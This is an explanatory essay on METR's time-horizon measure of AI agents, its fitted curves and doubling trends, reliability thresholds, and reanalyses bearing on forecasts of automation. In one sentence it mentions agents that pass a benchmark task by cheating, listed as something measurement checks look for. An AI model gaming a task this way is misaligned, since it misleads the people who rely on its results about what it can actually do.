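# Objections to forecasting transformative automation from the growth of AI task horizons

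## What a time horizon measures and the forecast built on it

An AI agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a command line. Its time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and maintains it. On METR's tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, the horizon of the best models has grown exponentially since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about a working week by November 2026.

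Forecasters have extended this growth to estimate when AI will bring about transformative automation, meaning that AI does so much of the economy's work, or of AI research, that the pace of growth or progress changes. If the horizon doubles every few months, they can count the doublings left until it reaches a month or a year of human work and estimate the date. Some critics doubt METR's numbers. Others accept the numbers but doubt that success on a self-contained programming task is much evidence of how AI would perform in a job. Which part of the forecast an objection challenges depends on how METR converts results on a set of tasks into a number of hours.

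### From tasks to a number of hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which starts with 170 tasks that a program can score. The shortest are 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Most of the rest come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. Seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

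The researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, on most of these tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length instead.

Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study and six times each in the later rounds described on METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Where a task yields a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level, which for the RE-Bench problems is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

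For each model, the researchers fit a logistic curve, the standard S-shaped curve for a probability, to success against the logarithm of human time:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

Here t is the number of minutes the task takes a human, and p is the probability that the model completes it. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The constant a is the log-odds on a one-minute task, since the logarithm of one is zero. The constant b is how much the log-odds drop each time the task length doubles. A model with a large b completes nearly all tasks up to some length and almost none beyond it, while the success rate of a model with a small b declines slowly as tasks get longer.

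The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, t = 2^(a/b). Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as p = σ((log h − log t)·β), where σ converts log-odds to a probability and the two constants are h, the 50% horizon, and β, which corresponds to b.

Suppose a is 4.14 and b is 0.6, which are invented but realistic values. The 50% horizon is then 2 to the power 6.9 minutes, or about two hours. On a 30-minute task the log-odds of success are 1.2, which is a 77% chance. On an eight-hour task they are −1.2, or 23%. The model reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This ratio is typical of the paper, where the 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

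The curve simplifies by treating the time a task takes humans as the only thing that makes it hard. Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose time horizon it then estimated at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon of two hours is therefore an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower than 50%.

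A long task also has to be a single coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### The trend and its updates

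Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the points. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, cited Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example of a frontier model, with a horizon of about 50 minutes. The later version cites OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes.

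The researchers trusted the slope of this line more than the position of any point on it. If they had picked tasks that models find unusually hard, every model's horizon would have been lower, but the rate of growth would have stayed about the same. METR also fitted other curves to the data up to March 2025. A straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, both fitted much worse than an exponential. METR rejected an S-curve, which levels off, because growth had not yet slowed and so the researchers could not estimate the ceiling from the data.

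In January 2026 METR released TH1.1, a revision of its TH1 task suite. The revision increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had timed only five of those 31. The table compares doubling times under the two suites.

| Models released | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
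| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row adds little independent information because METR did not re-run the models from before 2023 and used their old horizons in both columns. The other rows show faster growth because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models (two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%) and raised them for recent ones (GPT-5 rose by 55%). METR's explanation was that the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Some of the apparent speed-up therefore came from the choice of tasks, but even under the old suite, growth since 2024 was much faster than the long-run rate.

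By this time the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts a forecast that went wrong within weeks. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24 to allow for faster recent growth. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. An interval that wide is a sign of saturation, which means that models solve nearly all the tasks in a test and it can no longer distinguish between strong models. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated", and in May METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

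METR introduced a third task suite, TH2, on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. METR also added a few tasks that call for judgment, which no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

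### What a horizon does not mean

A time horizon is the amount of serial human labour, one person working straight through, that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent works unattended for 12 hours. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, put that mistake at the top of a list of misreadings in a January 2026 note for METR. When an agent completes a two-hour task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would, partly because it often writes in one go code that a programmer would build up by trial and revision. Nor does running for a day show that an agent has a one-day horizon, since a person may be able to do the same job in a few hours.

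Kwa also thought that people treated the figures as more precise than they were. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 at the time was four hours and 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Kwa wrote of having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because the same quirks in the tasks affect them all, but a lead of 10% or 20% still means very little.

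A time horizon also depends on the kind of work. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimated that one Claude model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The method may not work at all for some sets of tasks. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model succeeded, although price should track the hours an engineer would spend on the job, and Kwa did not know why.

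Even within software, METR measures task length by timing skilled people who are new to the project. It therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours. Someone who knows the code may need much less time.

A 50% horizon of four hours does not mean that a manager can hand the model every shorter task, and this is the misreading that matters most in practice. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are damaging and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also does not double the degree of automation. Kwa argues in a METR note that an AI which needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix. Estimating how much a given horizon speeds up research would require records of how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for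 it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

The published 80% horizons are less of a safeguard here than one might hope, because they are not separate measurements. METR fits the curve's only two constants to all the tasks at once, so a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very long tasks.

Despite these concessions, Kwa still stood by the slope, one doubling every six to seven months, and by the straight-line projection from it, which reaches a horizon of one working month in 2030. Kwa considered those the most important numbers in the paper, much more important than the horizon of any one model.

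### From the trend to automation

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours. That is 91 times o3's horizon of 110 minutes, or six and a half doublings. At 207 days per doubling, reaching it would take a little under four years from o3's release in April 2025. The paper's central estimate is slightly later, mid-2029, because o3 was above the trend line. The 80% interval starts in mid-2028 and ends in mid-2030 according to the discussion, or mid-2031 according to the introduction. If the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 persisted, the date would move up to around 2027. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that launched the paper, predicted that in under five years agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

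Repeating the calculation with figures from late 2026 gives earlier dates. Going from a working week to a working month takes about two doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon reaches a working month in mid-2027 and a working year in mid-2028. Others have used horizons to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. For example, *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about the TH1.1 release, estimates growth at about tenfold a year and takes this to suggest a median of three years to AGI, though it predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027.

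Between the trend and a date for transformative automation stand five separate claims, and each answers to its own kind of evidence.

1. METR measures the horizon correctly. Reanalysis of METR's data bears on this, such as the more flexible curves that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted or the uncertain human times that ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, fed through the calculation, and so do checks for agents that pass a task by cheating.
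2. The tasks stand for valuable work. The evidence comes from audits of the tasks, from horizons on other kinds of work, from experiments with messy or context-heavy jobs, and from AI companies' records of what their models do for their own staff.
3. Success half the time is useful. This is partly arithmetic, since the fitted curve shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as a job demands more reliability, and partly a matter of what it costs to find and repair a failure.
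4. The growth will continue. Here one can look at whether the doubling time has held so far and at what has been driving it, such as computing power and new training methods.
5. Some horizon length, a month or a year, is enough for automation. Nobody can test this directly yet, so the evidence is indirect: forecasting models, and measurements of how much AI already speeds up research.

Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to whether results on their tasks carry over to real ones, neither of which their error bars cover. The second concern is reasonable because a program scores every task in the suite. Toby Ord points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, works best on tasks that can be scored automatically. Models could therefore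 improve faster on these tasks than on real work.

How much an objection delays the forecast depends on whether it concerns the level of the horizon or its growth rate. If the horizon on valuable work is ten times shorter than on METR's tasks but grows at the same rate, it is 3.3 doublings behind, which delays the forecast by 23 months at the original seven-month doubling time and by only 12 months at the recent one. Kwa and colleagues could therefore say that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, agents would be doing days or weeks of human software work in under a decade. Slower growth would delay the forecast far more. If the horizon on real work doubled every 14 months instead of every seven, the six and a half doublings to a working month would take more than seven and a half years, and the gap between horizons on METR's tasks and on real work would keep widening. Naam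 (2026) makes both objections in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's records that horizons on real work are far shorter than the METR trend implies and that the gap is widening.

The claim about a sufficient length is harder to express in doublings. Kwa and colleagues chose a month for two reasons. First, the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month for a task would have to be better than people at writing large software applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. But Ngo had tasks of every kind in mind, while METR's are software and research tasks, a difference Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Second, new employees become worth their pay after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job as they do. That is a reasonable guess,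 but a suite of self-contained tasks cannot test whether an agent can learn a job.

Kwa has since become warier of long horizons. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but the tasks behind the trend involve no interaction with a person. In a METR note, Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project alone. Kwa's answer was that the tasks don't determine which.

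## How the required success rate changes the horizon

Most forecasts extrapolate the 50% horizon, but few employers would call a job automated if half of the work were wrong. Ho (2025) argues in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that real tasks often need a success rate of 95% or higher. The fitted curve gives a horizon for any success rate, and the horizon becomes very short when the required rate is high.

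### From 50% to 99%

On METR's logistic curve, the odds of failure on a task of length t are (1 − p)/p = (t/h)^β, where h is the 50% horizon. Solving for t gives the horizon at success rate p:

t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At a 50% success rate, the bracket equals 1, so t equals h. The bracket falls to 1/4 at 80%, 1/19 at 95% and 1/99 at 99%. When β is small, the curve is flat and the horizon falls a long way as the required success rate rises. β is defined using natural logarithms, so multiplying it by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) gives b, the drop in log-odds each time the task length doubles.

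In February 2026, METR initially estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours for a 50% success rate and one hour and three minutes for 80%. The 50% horizon is 13.8 times as long as the 80% horizon, so the logistic curve through both points has a slope β of ln 4 / ln 13.8, or 0.53. That curve gives a horizon of about three minutes at 95% and nine seconds at 99%.

METR revised those inputs less than two weeks later, on March 3, when it removed a penalty term that had made all its fitted curves too flat. This lowered the 50% horizon to 11 hours and 59 minutes. Figures in a later METR research note imply that the 80% horizon rose to about one hour and ten minutes. With these values, β is about 0.6, and the horizons are five minutes at 95% and 19 seconds at 99%. The correction lowered the 50% horizon by about a sixth but more than doubled the 99% horizon.

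Opus 4.6's success rate also falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer. Its log-odds of success fall by about 0.4 per doubling of task length. The average across models on METR's original suite was roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). With that average slope, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about where the best models stood in November 2026, would have a horizon of eight hours at an 80% success rate, 80 minutes at 95% and 12 minutes at 99%.

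### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

In METR's suite, only single-step tasks are as short as nine seconds. The data do not show that a model that completes many day-long programming tasks cannot be trusted with anything longer than nine seconds, and it would be odd if that were true.

METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a model would have to complete about 300 varied tasks of similar length without failing. The whole TH1.1 suite is smaller than that, and its tasks range in length from about a second to 30 hours. If 2% of the tasks were impossible or wrongly scored, no model could get above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

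The 99% figure comes from the slope of the fitted curve, which a few results can change. A logistic curve puts the failure rate near zero on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail easy tasks, and those failures flatten the whole curve. METR tested how much this matters by changing every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better.

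Errors in task length also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of single human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. If an eight-hour task is mislabeled as a two-hour task, a model that fails it seems less reliable on two-hour tasks than it is. METR's rough correction for such errors raises Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by only 9%, but the errors affect horizons at stricter thresholds more.

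The reliability objection doesn't depend on the nine-second figure, because the 80% horizon, which is much better supported, is already several times shorter than the 50% horizon.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes counted in human working time. Its success rate then decays exponentially, as a radioactive sample does, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), which gives a different formula for the horizon at success rate p:

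t = h · ln(p) / ln(0.5)

If the chance of failure per unit of task length is constant, every model's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The next table applies both curves to the first published figures for Opus 4.6. It also adds a Weibull curve, which generalises Ord's by letting the failure rate rise or fall during a task. The Weibull curve passes through the same 50% and 80% points as the logistic curve.

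| Required success rate | Logistic | Constant failure rate | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 hours | 14.5 hours | 14.5 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 3 minutes | 4.7 hours | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 95% | 3 minutes | 64 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 9 seconds | 13 minutes | 3 seconds |

Ord's curve fit the models of early 2025 well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is 0.25, and a constant failure rate predicts 0.32, a difference within the noise. Ord judged by eye that the exponential fit about as well as METR's curve, with one parameter instead of two.

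A constant failure rate is a poor fit for Opus 4.6. Even from the corrected 50% horizon of 12 hours, it predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours. METR tried a range of other curves on recent models, including some with no assumed shape, and the 80% horizon at most doubled. For Opus 4.6, doubling gives about two hours and 20 minutes, which is still below 3.9 hours.

By February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord had dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate because Weibull fits to METR's data showed that the rate declined as a task went on for every model. Agents therefore do better than a constant rate predicts on tasks beyond their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. The data hardly distinguish the Weibull from the logistic, which fits slightly better, though Ord finds the Weibull more plausible in advance. Ord estimates that the 99% horizons from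 the two models differ by a factor of 20, and calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

### What the curves reveal about mistakes

A constant failure rate would suggest that a task is a chain of steps, each of which must succeed, and that agents seldom recover from an early mistake. A declining rate sounds more encouraging, because it could mean that an agent that gets through the start of a task has understood it and is less likely to fail later. The same fits show an even steeper decline for people, which might mean that people are better at correcting their own mistakes.

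But the curve alone doesn't support that reading, because it compares different tasks rather than following one task from start to finish. A hypothetical agent might have a constant failure rate within each task, with a half-life of one hour on half the tasks of each length and 16 hours on the rest. It would succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. If all tasks shared one constant failure rate, 73% success at one hour would imply only 8% at eight hours. The failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, though it is constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the half-life paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any logistic horizon curve with β of one or less could come from such a mix of constant failure rates. That covers every model whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon.

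Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show whether a model fails at random or fails on particular tasks. Zhao used them to estimate whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task, and found no model for which the data clearly showed a decline. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the evidence suggested that the rate rises as a task goes on, as it would if errors compounded. I would not rely on that result, because it disappears in the TH1.1 data when the analysis keeps only the tasks that people were actually timed on, and because it depends on the assumption that a long task behaves like a shorter one continued. Testing that assumption would require runs of the same task cut to several lengths.

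The repeated runs show that failures cluster on particular tasks. If a model's chance of success depended only on task length, about 60% of its sets of runs on a task would be all successes or all failures, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon for succeeding four times out of four is about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the four attempts were independent, it would be about seven times shorter on a curve of average slope. A model is thus more consistent on any one task than its 80% or 95% horizon suggests. Much of its unreliability comes from consistently failing some tasks, so a user who has learned to recognise the tasks it can do can delegate them with more confidence than the curve implies.

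### What half-reliable work is worth

Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how long it takes to find and fix failures. Suppose checking an AI's attempt takes a fraction c of the time a person would need to do the task, and the person redoes every failed attempt from scratch. If the AI's success rate is p, the person spends on average c + (1 − p) of the original time. Delegation saves time whenever c is smaller than p, so at a 50% success rate it saves time if checking takes less than half as long as doing the task.

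If checking a task takes a tenth of the time needed to do it, and a person redoes the failures, a 50% success rate leaves 60% of the human labour, so a person gets through about 1.7 times as much work. At 95% they get through nearly seven times as much, and at 99% about nine times. Half-reliable work is therefore useful, but this isn't enough to support a forecast of transformative automation from the 50% horizon, because a person who has to redo half of the tasks can at most double their output, however fast or cheap the AI is. At very high success rates nearly all the remaining labour is checking, so making the model more reliable helps little unless people also trust it enough to check less.

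When nobody checks the work, the required success rate depends on how much damage a failure does. If an unnoticed mistake costs 100 times as much as the labour saved, delegation loses money on average below a 99% success rate. A failed prototype wastes an afternoon, whereas a faulty change to a payments system may cost far more than the programmer's wages. METR's tasks are among the more favourable cases because a program can score all of them.

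Retrying can also help when checking takes little effort, but its benefit is limited because failures cluster on certain tasks. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, so even unlimited attempts and a perfect checker would have raised its success rate on tasks of that length only to about two thirds.

Splitting a job into shorter pieces and checking each one looks more promising. If a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours, it succeeds at a one-hour piece 92% of the time under Ord's constant failure rate, 86% on a logistic curve of average slope and 77% on one as flat as Opus 4.6's. All three rates are much higher than the 50% for attempting the whole eight hours at once, provided that the pieces really are separate tasks. Cotra thinks a typical one-hour programming task is nearly impossible to divide and a month-long project is fairly easy to divide,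 although dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who can't see the whole project might take two months.

People fail too, so AI success rates should be compared with human rates rather than with 100%. The people METR timed completed about half of the 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of those around 12 hours long. Ho accepts the comparison but notes that many of them lacked the right expertise or gave up, partly because the pay scheme rewarded moving on to another task. An employee doing familiar work would presumably fail less. When ErnestScribbler included failed human attempts in estimates of task length, the AI horizons rose by 28% to 47%. That is about half a doubling, whereas raising the required success rate from 50% to 95% shortens the horizon by nearly five doublings at the average slope.

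### Whether stricter horizons grow as fast

Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon, but it delays a forecast by a fixed number of doublings only if the shorter horizon doubles at the same rate as the longer one. METR's long-run data support this assumption, since its 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost identical rates up to 2025. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

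The figures for individual frontier models since then are less regular. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, recorded METR's estimates for o3 and GPT-5 when GPT-5 came out. The table lists them with earlier and later estimates. METR has since revised some of these numbers, and the last row comes from the larger TH1.1 suite.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
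| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (corrected) | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10.3 |

In the year or so between the first and last of these models, the 50% horizon doubled every 3.3 months and the 80% horizon every 5.4 months. Taken at face value, these rates are a serious problem for anyone who extends the recent 50% trend and assumes that reliable work follows at the same pace.

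Part of the gap probably comes from how the curves are fitted. METR estimates a separate slope for each model, and the slope is the noisiest part of the fit. When METR made all models share one slope, the curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than any alternative it tried, and Nguyen and Fithian found the shared slope better on 11 of their 12 measures. These results suggest that much of the widening is noise. They aren't independent proof that the two horizons grow equally fast, because a shared slope fixes the ratio between them for every model. The shared slope also weakens the headline trend, because it puts Opus 4.6 at roughly one hour and 36 minutes at 80% but only eight hours and 20 minutes at 50%, about 30% below the corrected figure.

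If the slopes do match, the horizon at success rate p trails the 50% horizon by ln(p/(1 − p))/b doublings. For the average b of 0.6, that is 2.3 doublings at 80%, 4.9 at 95% and 7.7 at 99%. At the original doubling time of seven months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about four and a half years after the 50% horizon, close to the four years that Ord calculated from a constant failure rate. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the delays are eight months for 80%, 18 for 95% and 28 for 99%. At that pace, the 50% horizon would reach a working month in mid-2027, the 95% horizon around the end of 2028 and the 99% horizon in late 2029.

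## What reanalysis of METR's data shows

METR publishes its agents' results and its analysis code, so anyone can refit the curves and check which conclusions hold. Several people did so in 2026, including a statistician who works with METR. Most of their corrections change the estimated horizons by a factor of about two or less and barely change the growth rate. The newest models are the exception, because their horizons depend on a few long tasks, and errors in those tasks also affect the recent growth rate.

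### A fitting error and other curves

In March 2026 the statistician Alexander Barry explained in a research note for METR how the penalty term had distorted the horizons. METR's program chose the values of h and β that made the observed successes and failures most probable, but the penalty subtracted β² from each curve's score, which favoured flat curves. A strong model's results lie mostly on tasks shorter than its horizon, and a flat curve fitted to those results falls to 50% at a longer task length than a steep one. The penalty therefore raised the horizons of strong models, and correcting the error lowered them by up to 20%. The effect was reversed for weak models, whose horizons the penalty tended to reduce.

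Overestimating a newer model's horizon also exaggerates the growth rate, though in this case only slightly. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023. The original estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 implies that the horizon doubled every 4.5 months between the two models, and the corrected estimate of 12 hours implies that it doubled every 4.7 months.

Barry then tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. One capped the success rate at 99.5%, to allow for occasional slips on trivial tasks. Another treated repeated attempts at a task as related rather than independent. Several, such as a rolling average of success rates, assumed no particular shape. To compare them, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks and checked how well it predicted the missing ones. The shared-slope logistic curve predicted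 best, but most of the other logistic fits, the Weibull curve and a local regression did almost as well.

The 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable methods, more than for any other model in the comparison. Most of the alternative methods lowered it, by up to 35%. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, a 35% reduction equals about two months of progress. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a post by shash42 (2025), noted that many curves besides the logistic also produce exponential growth.

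### Too few long tasks

Barry concluded that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. METR's confidence intervals already allow for this. METR calculates them by repeatedly drawing a random sample of task families, then of tasks within those families, then of attempts at each task, and refitting the curve each time. The intervals therefore show how much a horizon might have changed if METR had written different tasks of the same general kind. They often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

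One of Barry's checks shows that a few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%. But it cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6, the leading model, by 40%, or about three quarters of a doubling, to seven hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from the five RE-Bench machine-learning problems, all of which are public. On four of them, Opus 4.5's success rate ranged from zero to 50%, while Opus 4.6's was at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at optimisation problems, the kind RE-Bench contains.

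The suite has always had few tasks near the time horizons of the best models. In 2025 it had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the frontier horizon for much of that year. TH1.1 has more long tasks, but only five of its 228 take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. It also has 82 tasks of less than four minutes, which, according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, provide almost no information about strong models, because such models pass nearly all of them.

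With only five tasks at a given length, the result on a single task can change the implied horizon by a factor of 2.5. Suppose a model always passes two of the five and always fails the other three. Its log-odds of success at that length are −0.4, but would be +0.4 if it passed one more. On a curve of average slope, that difference equals 1.35 doublings of the horizon. Running the agent more times hardly helps, because it tends to fail the same tasks every time. The other 223 tasks make the estimate more stable, but only if the curve has the same shape at this length as it does on shorter tasks.

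METR was in this situation when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026. The 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a range of 2.7 doublings, or almost ten months of progress at the recent rate. The upper end was below Opus 4.6's, which was 66 hours, although Mythos Preview was the stronger model. Neither upper end deserves much weight, because both are well beyond the length of the longest task in the suite.

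*You're gonna need a bigger boat* objects that METR's intervals fail to separate models of obviously different ability, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later. This is a fair complaint about the chart but overstates the problem with the data. METR draws its random samples separately for each model, even though all the models faced the same tasks. If the suite's two-hour tasks happen to be unusually easy, both models' horizons will be too long, but the comparison between them will be less affected. Two models' intervals can therefore overlap even when it is clear which model has the longer horizon.

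### Errors in the human times

METR's intervals treat each task's length as exact, but some lengths come from a single timing and 29% from an expert's estimate. Random errors add noise, and they also tend to make the highest recorded lengths too high, so the longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than their labels. A model that passes them is then credited with more human time than it should be.

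Barry gauged the effect in two ways. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Barry also added further random errors to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with no errors. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of seven hours and 38 minutes, 36% below the published figure. The extrapolation is shaky, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Barry could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Still, after the adjustment, four different curves all gave horizons between six hours 49 minutes and seven hours 51 minutes.

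The table shows what the various choices do to Opus 4.6's 50% horizon.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | Doublings below the published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure, after the March correction | 11 hours 59 minutes | 0 |
| Task lengths capped at eight hours | about 10.5 hours | 0.2 |
| One slope for all models | 8 hours 20 minutes | 0.5 |
| Adjusted for errors in task length | 7 hours 38 minutes | 0.7 |
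| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 0.7 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1.2 |

If every model's horizon fell by the same proportion, even the reduction in the last row would delay a forecast by only about four months at the recent doubling time. But the adjustment for errors in task length hardly changes the horizons of models older than Opus 4.5, so it also slows the growth rate. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the published horizons doubled every 3.3 months. With Opus 4.6 at seven hours and 38 minutes, the doubling time becomes about four months, which is still much shorter than the original seven.

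In a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler examined the same weakness across the whole trend by propagating the uncertainty in the human times to the horizons and then to the doubling time. The confidence intervals on the horizons widened by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

A shared timing error distorts the level of the horizons more. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Barry's separate estimate of the spread between individual timings is similar, at a factor of 2.2. The growth rate would stay the same, so a forecast would move earlier or later by only 1.2 doubling times, which is a little over four months at the recent pace and about eight months at the original one.

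Some of METR's choices make the horizons too short. Kwa explained in a note for METR (2026) that the researchers left failed human attempts out of the time estimates because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Treating someone who gives up after three hours as evidence that the task takes longer than three hours would raise those estimates. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would add about another 25%. These corrections partly offset Barry's, so it is unclear whether the published horizons are too long overall, though those at the top of the chart probably are.

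The reanalysis in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* found much faster growth using a different measure. It defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

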